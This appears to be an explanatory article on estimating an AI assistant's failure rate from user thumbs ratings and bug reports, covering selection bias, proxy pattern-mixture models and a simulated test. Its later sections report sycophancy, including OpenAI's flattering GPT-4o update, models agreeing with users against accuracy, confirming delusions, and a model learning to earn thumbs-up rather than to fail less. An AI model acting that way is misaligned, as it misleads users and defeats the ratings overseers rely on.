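The model appears to estimate from the ratings something that Morandi and Viswanathan show can't be estimated from ratings alone. The extra information comes from the assumed distribution of the error terms. In practice, analysts also want a variable that affects whether users rate but not whether the assistant fails. A company could create one by showing a larger rating prompt in a random half of conversations. If the share of thumbs-down ratings falls as more users respond, the model extrapolates that trend to estimate the share if everyone responded.

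But suppose the prompt doubles the rating rates for coding conversations, to 5% for failures and 1% for successes. κ is still 5, and 36% of ratings are thumbs-down with or without the prompt. Under the normal model, a share that doesn't change as more people respond implies that the errors are uncorrelated. The model would therefore treat selection as ignorable and estimate a 36% failure rate for coding, when the true rate is 10%. The random prompt was a sound experiment, but the model's assumption about how rating rates respond to it was wrong.

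### Sensitivity analysis with a proxy

Roderick Little, Rebecca Andridge and others developed the *proxy pattern-mixture model*, which makes its untestable assumption explicit. The analyst uses data from the respondents to predict the outcome from recorded variables, then compares the average of this prediction, called the *proxy*, among respondents with its average in the population. If the rated conversations look unusually likely to fail judging by their tasks, they may also be unusually likely to fail in ways that the log does not record.

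A number φ between 0 and 1 sets how far to take this. At φ = 0, selection depends only on the proxy and is ignorable. At φ = 1, it depends only on the outcome itself. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model imagines an underlying score that produces a failure when it is above zero. It estimates the average score of the unrated conversations as

average score of rated ones + g × (gap in the proxy),

where g = (φ + (1 − φ)c) / (φc + (1 − φ)).

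Here c is the correlation between the proxy and the score, and the gap is the average proxy value for unrated conversations minus the average for rated ones, in standard deviations. The multiplier g rises from c at φ = 0 to 1 at φ = 0.5 and 1/c at φ = 1. With a weak proxy, such as one with c = 0.25, g ranges from 0.25 to 4, so the results depend heavily on φ.

*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (Andridge, 2023) applied the method to the Facebook and Census Bureau vaccine surveys. The proxy used age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and its correlation with vaccination ranged from about 0.25 to slightly above 0.5. When Andridge treated every value of φ as equally likely, the model's intervals contained the official vaccination rate in every wave of both surveys, whereas the surveys' own intervals contained it only twice. The model also correctly indicated in every wave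 that the surveys overestimated vaccination. At φ = 0.5, the value that Little and colleagues recommend for a single estimate, its estimates were very close to the official rate for the Facebook survey but corrected too much in the early waves of the Census Bureau survey.

This is impressive, but Andridge did the analysis after the official figures were available, and the intervals can be very wide. For reluctance to get vaccinated, the intervals averaged about 40 points wide in the Census Bureau survey and 30 in the Facebook survey. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) extends the approach to regression coefficients, which would let a company test comparisons between tasks as well as overall rates.

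φ cannot be estimated from the sample, but Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, show how to judge whether a value is plausible by working out how strongly the chance of responding would depend on the outcome. In their example, 17.7% of participants in the Census Bureau survey were missing a score for anxiety and depression. Setting φ to 1 would imply that about 75% of people with the worst possible score had failed to provide it, which Yiadom and Andridge consider extreme. They find that values of φ above 0.5 often imply unrealistic selection. A company could make a similar check by calculating the κ that a given φ implies.

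In the running example, with task as the only variable, φ = 0.5 gives an estimate of about 20% when κ is 5, far better than the 45% from poststratification. But when selection is ignorable, the same φ gives about 4%, while poststratification gives the correct 15%. In both cases, people who ask for advice rate more often than programmers even when the assistant succeeds. The model treats their overrepresentation as a sign that failure itself attracts ratings, which is true only in the first case.

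## A simulated test on language-model ratings

An analyst who can't measure κ may still have a rough idea of it, for example that users are a few times more likely to rate a failure than a success. A Bayesian model can use this idea as a prior distribution. In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan, of the networking company Cisco, tested this approach on data with a known failure rate.

### From scored answers to simulated ratings

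The data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four language-model answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. Morandi and Viswanathan sampled 5,000 prompts with their 20,000 answers and counted scores of 7 or more as successes. The share of successes, which they report as *quality*, was 62.5%, so the failure rate was 37.5%. GPT-4's scores have biases, but the test only requires a known rate to recover.

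To form cells, Morandi and Viswanathan converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used an algorithm to group similar prompts. This produced 18 clusters, on topics such as debugging, factual questions and creative writing. They dropped the answers whose prompts fitted no cluster, about 49% of the total, which left 10,232 answers.

They then simulated users who decide whether to rate each answer. In each cluster, the share of successes that users rated was a random number between 2% and 12%. κ was a random number between 1 and a maximum, which was 10 in the main test. It was drawn so that a value from 1 to 2 was as likely as a value from 2 to 4. The simulated users never misjudged an answer, so a thumbs-down always meant a failure.

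These users rated 16.7% of the answers. The published totals imply that they rated about 7% of successes and 33% of failures. Failures were therefore about 4.7 times as likely to receive a rating, close to the ratio of 5 in the running example.

### Estimates in the main test

Morandi and Viswanathan compared the raw ratings with one classical correction and five Bayesian models:

| Method | Estimated quality | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval for failure rate |
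|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw ratings | 26% | 74% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 38% | 62% | – |
| Poststratification with partial pooling | 36% | 64% | 61% to 67% |
| No clusters, two rating rates | 37% | 63% | 41% to 81% |
| Two rating rates shared by all clusters | 85% | 15% | 14% to 17% |
| Two rating rates per cluster, weak priors | 30% | 70% | 47% to 86% |
| Two rating rates per cluster, informative priors | 55% | 45% | 28% to 62% |
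| True value | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives a rating more weight if users rate few of the answers in its cluster. If they rate 5% of a cluster, each rating counts as 20 answers. A cluster with Nⱼ answers and nⱼ ratings contributes Nⱼ × (thumbs-down / nⱼ) failures to the total, the same as in poststratification without pooling. This weighting removed about a third of the raw error. Adding partial pooling made the estimate slightly worse, probably because it pulled clusters towards an average that was too high.

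Only the model with informative priors came within 10 points of the truth, and only its interval contained it.

### How the models replace the missing equation

A cluster, like any other cell, has only two counts, which can't determine three unknowns: its failure rate, κ, and the share of successes that users rate. The models differ in what they use in place of a third count.

Ordinary poststratification sets κ to 1. That leaves two unknowns, which the ratings determine, so the interval is narrow. But the estimate is wrong whenever κ isn't 1.

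The model with shared rating rates allows κ to differ from 1 but gives it the same value in every cluster. The 36 counts are more than enough to estimate its 20 unknowns (18 failure rates and two rating rates). But κ varied between clusters in the simulation, and the model's wrong assumption distorted its estimated failure rates. The interval was again narrow, this time 22 points too low.

Giving each cluster its own rating rates removes this error but again leaves the model one equation short. With weak priors, the interval was 39 points wide and still missed the truth. Morandi and Viswanathan interpret the width as an accurate reflection of how little can be learned from the ratings. The priors probably contributed to the miss, since they were less neutral than "weak" suggests. The model used the same prior for the average rating rate of successes and of failures, and it gave less than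 a 2% chance to an average above 33%, roughly the rate at which the simulated users rated failures.

The share of successes that users rate has an informative prior centred on 7%, with about two thirds of its probability between 4% and 11%. The prior for κ is also informative and is centred on 2.5, with about two thirds of its probability between 1.4 and 4.6. Morandi and Viswanathan put no informative prior on the failure rate. They considered one centred on a quality of about 60% but rejected it because it would have built in the answer that the model was meant to estimate.

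### Why cross-validation barely separates the models

Morandi and Viswanathan tried using *leave-one-out cross-validation* to choose between these models. It measures how well a model predicts each cluster's counts from the other 17 clusters. The score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigned to the actual counts, so higher is better.

| Model | Cross-validation score | Error in failure rate |
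|---|---:|---:|
| Informative priors | −133.6 | 8 points |
| Ordinary poststratification | −134.7 | 26 points |
| Weak priors | −135.1 | 32 points |
| Shared rating rates | −220.9 | 22 points |

The informed model ranked first by only 1.1, and Vehtari (2020) advises in *Cross-validation FAQ* that any difference below 4 be treated as small. The test clearly rejected only the model with shared rating rates, and that model was closer to the truth than ordinary poststratification.

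The scores are close because cross-validation compares predictions with the ratings that users gave, and the models disagree mainly about answers that nobody rated. A cluster with mostly thumbs-down may have a high failure rate or a high κ, and both explanations predict the same counts. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that such comparisons are unreliable when there are few observations or when the models make similar predictions. This test has few clusters, and its models predict similar counts.

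Even when every outcome is observed, errors that matter for a failure rate barely affect the score. *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance* (2015) gives an example in which the true share in a cell is 40%. Replacing a model off by two or four percentage points with one off by one point improves the score by only 0.0006 to 0.003 per observation. Over the roughly 1,700 ratings in the simulation, the total improvement would be between 1 and 5.

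*Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) describes a real survey with the same problem. A month before Slovenia voted on independence in December 1990, its government asked people whether they would vote and whether they favoured independence. Many left one or both questions unanswered. Four models with different assumptions about why people didn't answer fitted the data equally well, yet their estimates of the share of the population who would turn out and vote yes were 74%, 76%, 82% and 87%, compared with 88.5% in the actual vote.

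Each of these four models has a counterpart that fits equally well but treats the missing answers as ignorable. In Slovenia, the counterparts all gave 89%, closer to the actual result than any of the four. A model that allows for biased selection is therefore not automatically safer than one that doesn't.

Morandi and Viswanathan warn against choosing a model by cross-validation and recommend testing candidates on simulated data with a known failure rate. But the best model will depend on the values of κ chosen for the simulation. Kuh and colleagues suggest that comparisons with known truths or high-quality surveys may still be the best way to check MRP estimates.

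### Weaker and stronger bias

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the test with three other maximum values of κ. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points:

| Maximum κ | Answers rated | Raw ratings | Inverse-probability weighting | Ordinary poststratification | Informative priors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 9.8% | 18.0 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
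| 10 | 16.7% | 36.3 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 22.4% | 43.0 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The informed model is much more accurate than the others when users are more likely to rate failures than successes, and its error varies far less from row to row. But when κ is 1 everywhere, it corrects for a bias that isn't there. Its error is then five times that of the raw ratings, while ordinary poststratification is almost exact. The simulation did not test values of κ below 1, which would occur if satisfied users were more likely to respond. In that case, the prior would be even further from the truth.

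As a baseline, guessing a failure rate of 50% without using the ratings would have been off by 12.5 points in every row. The informed model clearly beats that guess in two rows, ties with it when κ is 1, and does slightly worse in the last row. Morandi and Viswanathan call their nearly balanced population a sweet spot for studying selection bias, but it also makes any method that leans towards 50% look good. If the true failure rate were 15%, the same guess would be off by 35 points.

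They also ran the main test 50 times with the same answers, drawing new rating rates, values of κ and ratings each time. The informed model's 95% interval was typically 40 points wide and contained the true rate in all 50 runs. The interval from ordinary poststratification was typically 6 points wide and never contained it. The informed model's average estimate of the failure rate was too high in 45 of the 50 runs, with a median of about 43%.

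Ordinary poststratification's 0 out of 50 is unsurprising, since its narrow intervals surround a biased estimate. The 50 out of 50 is less informative than it looks, because the simulation drew its values for rating behaviour from distributions very similar to the model's priors. When a simulation draws its values from the priors themselves, Bayesian inference ensures that the model's 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time on average.

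### How closely the priors match the simulation

The simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of successes, so the average was 7%, which is also the centre of the prior. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this centre on data from the simulator. For κ, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale was 3.2 for the simulated values and 2.5 for the prior. The standard deviations on that scale were also close, at 0.66 and 0.6.

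A rough calculation from the totals, ignoring clusters, shows how much this helped. Simulated users gave a thumbs-up to about 4.4% of all answers. If they rate 7% of successes, successes make up 4.4/7, or about 62%, of all answers, and the failure rate is 38%, almost exactly the true rate. If we instead assume that κ is 2.5, the 74% share of thumbs-down implies a failure rate of 53%. The model's estimate of 45% lies between these two.

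The priors therefore contain information about the failure rate, although none is placed on it directly. The company knows how many answers received a thumbs-up, so an assumption about how often users rate successes is also an assumption about how many successes there were.

The prior is centred on users rating 7% of good answers, which would be far from correct for some real products. Nam and colleagues found that developers at Google gave a thumbs rating on 0.6% of their turns with an assistant. If those developers had rated 7% of good answers, at most 9% of the assistant's answers could have been good. A company would need to move the prior to fit its own product.

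### Reading κ from a dashboard

Morandi and Viswanathan offer a shortcut for choosing the centres of the priors. The company assumes, for this step only, that half of the answers succeed. The share of successes that users rate is then twice the number of thumbs-up per answer, and κ is the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. In their example, users give a thumbs-up to 5% of answers and a thumbs-down to 10%, so the prior for the share of successes rated is centred on 10% and the prior for κ on 2.

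The true odds of failure are the odds of a thumbs-down divided by κ. This shortcut sets κ equal to the odds of a thumbs-down, so with a single cell the result is always 1, a failure rate of 50%, whatever the ratings are. The shortcut doesn't measure κ, because setting κ this way already assumes a 50% failure rate.

With several cells, the ratings affect the differences between cells but not the overall level. In the unfavourable version of the running example, users gave 1,050 thumbs-down and 790 thumbs-up, so the shortcut estimates κ as 1.3 instead of the true 5. Correcting each task with that value gives an overall failure rate of 38%, when the true rate is 15%. When selection was ignorable, users gave 210 thumbs-down and the same 790 thumbs-up. The shortcut then estimates κ as 0.27 instead of 1 and again gives 38%. The default centre of 2.5 would have given 26% in the unfavourable case,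 so recalibrating makes the estimate worse in this example.

The model uses these values as prior centres rather than fixed numbers, so the ratings and the other prior can move the estimate. But a κ of 5 is unlikely under the recalibrated prior because it is 2.2 standard deviations above the centre of 1.3.

Morandi and Viswanathan defend the shortcut by calculating κ for qualities from 30% to 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. In their example, κ would then be between 0.9 and 4.7. They say this fits comfortably within one standard deviation of the prior, but around a centre of 2 that band runs only from 1.1 to 3.6. The quality range also excludes a deployment they cite from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, which had a quality of 83%. At that quality, twice as many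 thumbs-down as thumbs-up would imply a κ of 9.8, almost five times the shortcut's value.

They also report that industry surveys find between 1.5 and 6 pieces of negative feedback for each positive one. The Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined had only about 0.25 thumbs-down for each thumbs-up. If differences between tasks are ignored, the default κ of 2.5 gives a failure rate of 9% for those ratings and the shortcut gives 50%, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between the two estimates.

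### The answers that fitted no cluster

The dropped answers are a separate problem. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that prompts unlike any others can't support a reliable estimate, and that forcing them into a cluster would make it less meaningful. The methods ranked the same in accuracy when they changed the minimum cluster size.

Leaving out the unclustered answers is reasonable for comparing methods, but a company that did so would be estimating the failure rate of a different population. Unusual requests may well be harder to answer. If the clustered half of the traffic failed 37.5% of the time and the other half 45%, the overall rate would be about 41%, and even a perfect estimate for the clusters would be almost four points too low. Keeping all the unclustered answers as one extra cell would avoid this error. The cell would be very mixed, so selection within it might not be ignorable,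 but in this study it would have held 9,768 answers, several times as many as the largest cluster.

### Varying the priors

Morandi and Viswanathan caution against relying on their default priors, which they made deliberately wide. They advise companies to vary the priors' centres and widths, and to check the estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged. They conclude that if the estimate changes dramatically across the plausible range of priors, the ratings contain too little information, whichever model the analyst picks.

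The running example fails this check. As κ increases from 1.4 to 4.6, a range that holds about two thirds of the default prior, the estimated failure rate falls from 37% to 16%. The true rate is 15%, just below the lowest of these estimates.

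## Whether a thumbs-down marks a failure

Real users sometimes misjudge answers. A programmer may give a thumbs-up to code that leaks passwords. Conversely, Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer can frustrate a developer who doesn't understand it. In the running example, every thumbs-down has so far marked a failure and every thumbs-up a success. The simulated users in Morandi and Viswanathan's test never misjudged an answer either.

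Let V be 1 if the user would give a conversation a thumbs-down when made to choose, and 0 if the user would give it a thumbs-up. The company sees V only for conversations that users rate. If the cells are right and users are as likely to rate conversations they dislike as ones they like, MRP estimates P(V = 1), the share of all conversations that users would have rated down. The failure rate is P(Y = 1), which can differ from P(V = 1) even if every user rates every conversation, so correcting for who responds cannot remove this difference.

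### Sensitivity and specificity

Doctors describe the errors of a medical test with two numbers, which also work for ratings. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of failures that users would rate down. *Specificity*, t, is the share of successes that they would rate up. If p is the failure rate, then

P(V = 1) = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p).

The first term is the failures that users catch, and the second is the successes that they wrongly fault. Solving for the failure rate gives

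p = (P(V = 1) − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1),

provided that s + t is greater than 1, which means that users are more likely to fault a failure than a success.

Suppose that users miss half of all failures and fault 2% of successes, so s is 0.5 and t is 0.98. If every user in the running example gave a rating, the company would see this:

| Task | True failure rate | Failures caught | Successes faulted | Share of thumbs-down |
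|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 10% | 3,000 | 1,080 | 6.8% |
| Writing | 20% | 3,000 | 480 | 11.6% |
| Personal advice | 30% | 1,500 | 140 | 16.4% |
| All | 15% | 7,500 | 1,700 | 9.2% |

An analyst who knew s and t could calculate the true rate as (9.2% − 2%) / (0.5 + 0.98 − 1) = 15%. The division also magnifies random error, so a margin of 2 points around the 9.2% becomes about 4 points around the 15%.

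The corrected rate depends heavily on the values the analyst assumes. It would be 9% if the analyst assumed that users catch 80% of failures, and 26% if the analyst assumed they catch 30%. Assuming that users fault 5% of successes instead of 2% would also lower the rate to 9%. Because the ratings contain no information about which values are right, someone has to estimate them by judging conversations against the written standard, as in an audit.

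The two kinds of error can cancel out. If 15% of conversations failed, and users missed half of the failures but gave a thumbs-down to 8.8% of the successes, the share of thumbs-down would also be 15%. Half of those conversations would be successes, though, so engineers reading them to find out what went wrong would waste half their time. The ratings would also understate progress. If a new version cut the failure rate to 10%, the share of thumbs-down would fall only to 12.9%, because any change in the failure rate is multiplied by s + t − 1, here about 0.41.

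Thumbs-down rates can also mislead when users notice failures more easily in some tasks than in others. Suppose the assistant fails 10% of the time in coding, 20% in writing and 30% in personal advice. If users catch 80%, 50% and 20% of those failures, respectively, and never give a thumbs-down to a success, the thumbs-down rates are 8%, 10% and 6%, so the task with the highest failure rate appears to have the lowest.

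### Crashes and refusals

Crashes, replies that break off halfway and refusals of reasonable requests are the easiest failures to see. Users recognize them at once, so sensitivity to them is probably close to 1.

Refusals complicate the other side of the formula. If someone asks for help with a crime, the written standard may require the assistant to refuse, and the user may well rate the refusal down. Users may also like a harmful answer, which helps explain why the prompts behind positive feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

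The quality of these prompts differed between the study's two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS, which comes from a website where people compare models, prompts that drew praise had the lowest average quality. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model out of its rules and praised it as encouragement. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, prompts that drew praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased with good answers to demanding requests. Positive feedback can therefore mean different things on different services.

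Refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before positive feedback as before negative feedback. All of this feedback comes from what users wrote, so the results may not apply exactly to thumbs ratings.

### Wrong facts

People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a system that commented on students' solutions to physics problems. Two human raters found errors in 13 of 64 comments, including correct approaches marked as mistakes and wrong concepts. Only two students mentioned an error in their written remarks. If each had noticed a different faulty comment, the students would have caught 2 of the 13, or about 15%.

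The students' scores were no better at separating correct comments from faulty ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who received a correct comment rated its correctness 4.3 on average, and those who received a faulty one rated it 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, but only nine students received a faulty comment, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Whether users learn the right answer afterwards seems to matter a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people talk with assistants that had a helpful, mixed or unhelpful record. Assistants with better records were more persuasive when participants got feedback after each conversation, but without feedback all the assistants were highly persuasive. Participants could still detect some errors. Before an assistant had any record, it was more persuasive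 when it argued for something true than for something false.

Programmers often learn that an answer is wrong because faulty code may not run, while a person who asks for the date of a treaty usually gets no such signal. The sensitivity of a thumbs-down to failures is therefore likely to vary between tasks. It is also likely to vary within a task like coding, where a syntax error shows up immediately but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

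### Flattery

Users may not notice a wrong fact, and they may even like *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when a frank answer would serve them better.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model by varying its instructions. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the baseline neither instruction. They first asked each version factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the most agreeable version 9%.

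Then 200 people each discussed three debatable policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the accurate version averaged 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, and the baseline averaged 4.4 and 4.3. A company that chose between these versions by user ratings would pick the less accurate one.

That doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The discussions were about opinions, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a friendlier version that disagreed just as often might have done better. Adding flattery didn't raise ratings significantly above the baseline in either agreeable version, possibly because the baseline was already sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would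 do so about half the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a flattering update to GPT-4o passed the company's checks. The update, released in ChatGPT in late April 2025, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. It writes that this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That may be true, but even if most thumbs-down mark real failures, many failures could still receive a thumbs-up.

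OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to test the update, along with users' choices between pairs of answers and data on how they used the product. The small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had reacted well. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the problem on too much focus on "short-term feedback".

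OpenAI can't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback was also among the signals the company monitored in the days after the launch, so it may have helped to expose the problem. Still, the episode shows the danger of using ratings both to train a model and to estimate how often it fails, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it fails less often.

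### Harm that users don't recognise

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, and say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user later. *Reality distortion potential*, the kind that concerns beliefs, is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

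Researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of general traffic in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

In Sharma and colleagues' sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample average. This was true for all three kinds of potential and consistent across topics.

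Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-up was again above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, since people who still believe something false have no reason to complain about it. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs. Sharma and colleagues explain the lower ratings by noting that signs of these two harms often include regret. For instance, some users sent a romantic partner a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them.

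These results are weaker evidence of misclassification than they may seem. A conversation with disempowerment potential may do no harm, so a thumbs-up could be correct. The results also compare different conversations, so they can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. On the other hand, users who regretted a conversation a week later had probably already rated it, and the data omit any regret they didn't mention to Claude.

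Harms this rare hardly affect the overall failure rate. At 0.076%, the running example would have 76 such conversations among 100,000. Even if users gave all 76 a thumbs-up, the overall estimate would be less than 0.1 percentage points too low. But the rate of the harm itself is hard to estimate. If users rated 1% of these conversations, the company would expect fewer than one rating from them in a month, and any rating it did get would probably be favourable.

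### Why the rise in rated conversations has no clear cause

In the rated data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude's behaviour, in its users, or in which users give ratings.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, whereas a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Conversations on high-risk topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the increase, because disempowerment potential rose within those topics too. Signs that users were vulnerable, such as a mental health crisis, also became more common. Users might have been in more difficulty or more willing to talk about it, or more of the vulnerable users might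 have started giving ratings.

Better models could even produce such a rise by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose that 4% of rated interactions have disempowerment potential, and that the only change is that users give fewer thumbs-down because the assistant makes fewer simple errors. If this accounted for the whole increase in the share of thumbs-up, from 72.8% to 83.7%, the number of ratings would fall by 13%, and the 4% would become 4.6%. Disempowerment potential would appear to have grown by about a seventh, although it was as common in the assistant's conversations as before.

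A random sample of general traffic from each month would have removed the uncertainty about who gives ratings, but Anthropic does not keep unrated conversations long enough to draw one.

### When the mix of failures changes

Since users notice some kinds of failure more than others, their overall sensitivity depends on which kinds are common. The 15,000 failures in the running example might divide up as follows (the shares that users notice are invented, and the table leaves out successes that users wrongly fault):

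| Kind of failure | Failures | Share users rate down | Thumbs-down if everyone rated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crashes and wrongful refusals | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 |
| Wrong facts | 7,000 | 40% | 2,800 |
| Flattery | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Hidden harm | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All | 15,000 | 50% | 7,500 |

Crashes and wrongful refusals make up a third of the failures but 60% of the thumbs-down ratings, while flattery and hidden harm make up a fifth of the failures but less than 3% of the ratings.

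Suppose that a new version halves the crashes and wrongful refusals but doubles the flattery. Failures fall only slightly, from 15,000 to 14,500, while thumbs-down fall by 29%, from 7,500 to 5,350. An analyst who applied the old version's measured sensitivity of 50% to the new version would estimate a failure rate of 10.7%, when the true rate is 14.5%. Assigning users to the two versions at random would not help, because the versions differ in how visible their failures are. The analyst would have to measure sensitivity again for each version, or separately for each kind of failure.

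### Better work with lower ratings

Users can also give low ratings to an assistant that helps them do better work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft Research in which 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, a random half used a version that asked them to state their goal and readers, then helped them break the task into parts. The other half used an ordinary chat window beside a document.

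A language model scored the briefs from 1 to 4 without information on how the writers had worked. The guided group scored 0.09 points higher, a modest gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs also preferred the guided group's. However, the guided group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a scale from 1 to 5. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding.

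The guided group's lower ratings may have been reasonable. They spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 minutes for the other group, and someone in a hurry could fairly call that less helpful. But their ratings could not reflect a benefit that appeared later. When both groups wrote the second brief in the ordinary chat window, the guided group still wrote slightly better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions. A company that chose between the versions by ratings alone would drop the guided one without learning of either effect.

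### The case for the user's verdict

The strongest objection is that an assistant exists to serve its users, so a conversation that satisfies the user has succeeded. If the company wants to know how many conversations leave users dissatisfied, Y and V are the same by definition. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 1, and the only remaining problem is that only some users give ratings. For a birthday poem or a change of tone in an email, it is hard to think of a better standard than whether the user was pleased.

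Users also know things that outside judges don't, such as what they meant by an ambiguous request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise flawed answers with or without the user's feedback. Revisions made without the feedback fixed the flaw less often, but a language model acting as judge preferred them in most comparisons. A company that replaced its users' verdicts with such a judge's could miss real failures.

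Satisfaction has commercial value too. Nam and colleagues scored the mood of developers' messages over four weeks and checked who used the assistant again in the next four. Happier developers were more likely to return, though the correlation was only 0.15.

This argument holds for satisfaction, but a thumbs rating records satisfaction at one moment. The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted were presumably content with them when they pressed send. Their later judgment is also a user's judgment, and it arguably matters more. Sharma and colleagues also take users' wishes into account. Their definition of disempowerment depends partly on the user's own values, and they accept that people may sometimes genuinely want to defer to an assistant.

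Other failures are still failures when the user is satisfied. Advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine is wrong even if the patient is grateful for it, and a security hole can harm people who never used the assistant. In the example where users miss half of all failures, they would rate down 9.2% of conversations, while 15% fall short of the written standard. A company needs the first number to decide whether people enjoy its product and the second to decide whether the product is safe to rely on.

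## Bug reports and incident reports, which record only failures

Users who file a bug report usually describe what went wrong, so an engineer can check the complaint against the written standard and catch mistakes more easily than with thumbs-down ratings. But users don't file bug reports about conversations that went well, and MRP needs data on successes as well as failures.

The regression in MRP predicts Y, which is 1 for every accurate report. Raising the baseline always improves the fit, because it brings the predicted failure rate closer to 100%. A prior can stop the baseline from rising forever, but then the estimate depends on the prior. The analyst could instead count every conversation without a report as a success. The regression would then predict whether a user reports a conversation, not whether it failed. Poststratification wouldn't help either. If cell j has mⱼ reports, the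 weighted average is

Σ Nⱼ × (mⱼ/Nⱼ) / N = total reports / N,

which the analyst could have calculated without any cells.

### The same reports from different failure rates

Suppose that every report is accurate and concerns one conversation. In any cell,

reports / conversations = failure rate × share of failures that users report.

The company knows only the product on the left, so two very different products can look identical:

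| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 15% | 1.5% |
| Failures | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of failures reported | 1% | 10% |
| Reports | 150 | 150 |

Product B might have a "report" link under every answer, while product A hides its form in a settings menu. With 150 reports, the failure rate could be from 0.15%, if users report every failure, to 100%, if they report one in 667.

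Cities face the same problem when residents report fallen trees. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a city can't separate how often incidents occur from how readily people report them if it ignores repeat reports. Their method uses the first report to establish that a tree has fallen, then estimates the reporting rate from further reports made before an inspection. If residents file 100 further reports about 200 trees over a combined 1,000 days, the rate is 0.1 per day, so the first report comes an average of 10 days after a tree falls. In New York, Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported incidents at three times the rate of residents of Queens.

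A company might use this method for a bug that many users run into. It doesn't work for a single failed conversation, because usually only one user could report it. The basic model also assumes that reports arrive at a steady rate, which is wrong if one person's public complaint prompts others to complain.

### What else changes the count

A user may send the same complaint through a form and by email, which creates a duplicate. But if a thousand users report the same outage, the right count is a thousand if the company is measuring failed conversations and one if it is measuring bugs. One report can also cover many failures, as when a user complains that the assistant has been inventing citations all week.

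A report from outside the developer may not identify the conversation or even the model version. If another firm runs the model under its own brand, the developer may not know how many conversations took place, and then it can't calculate reports per conversation, let alone a failure rate.

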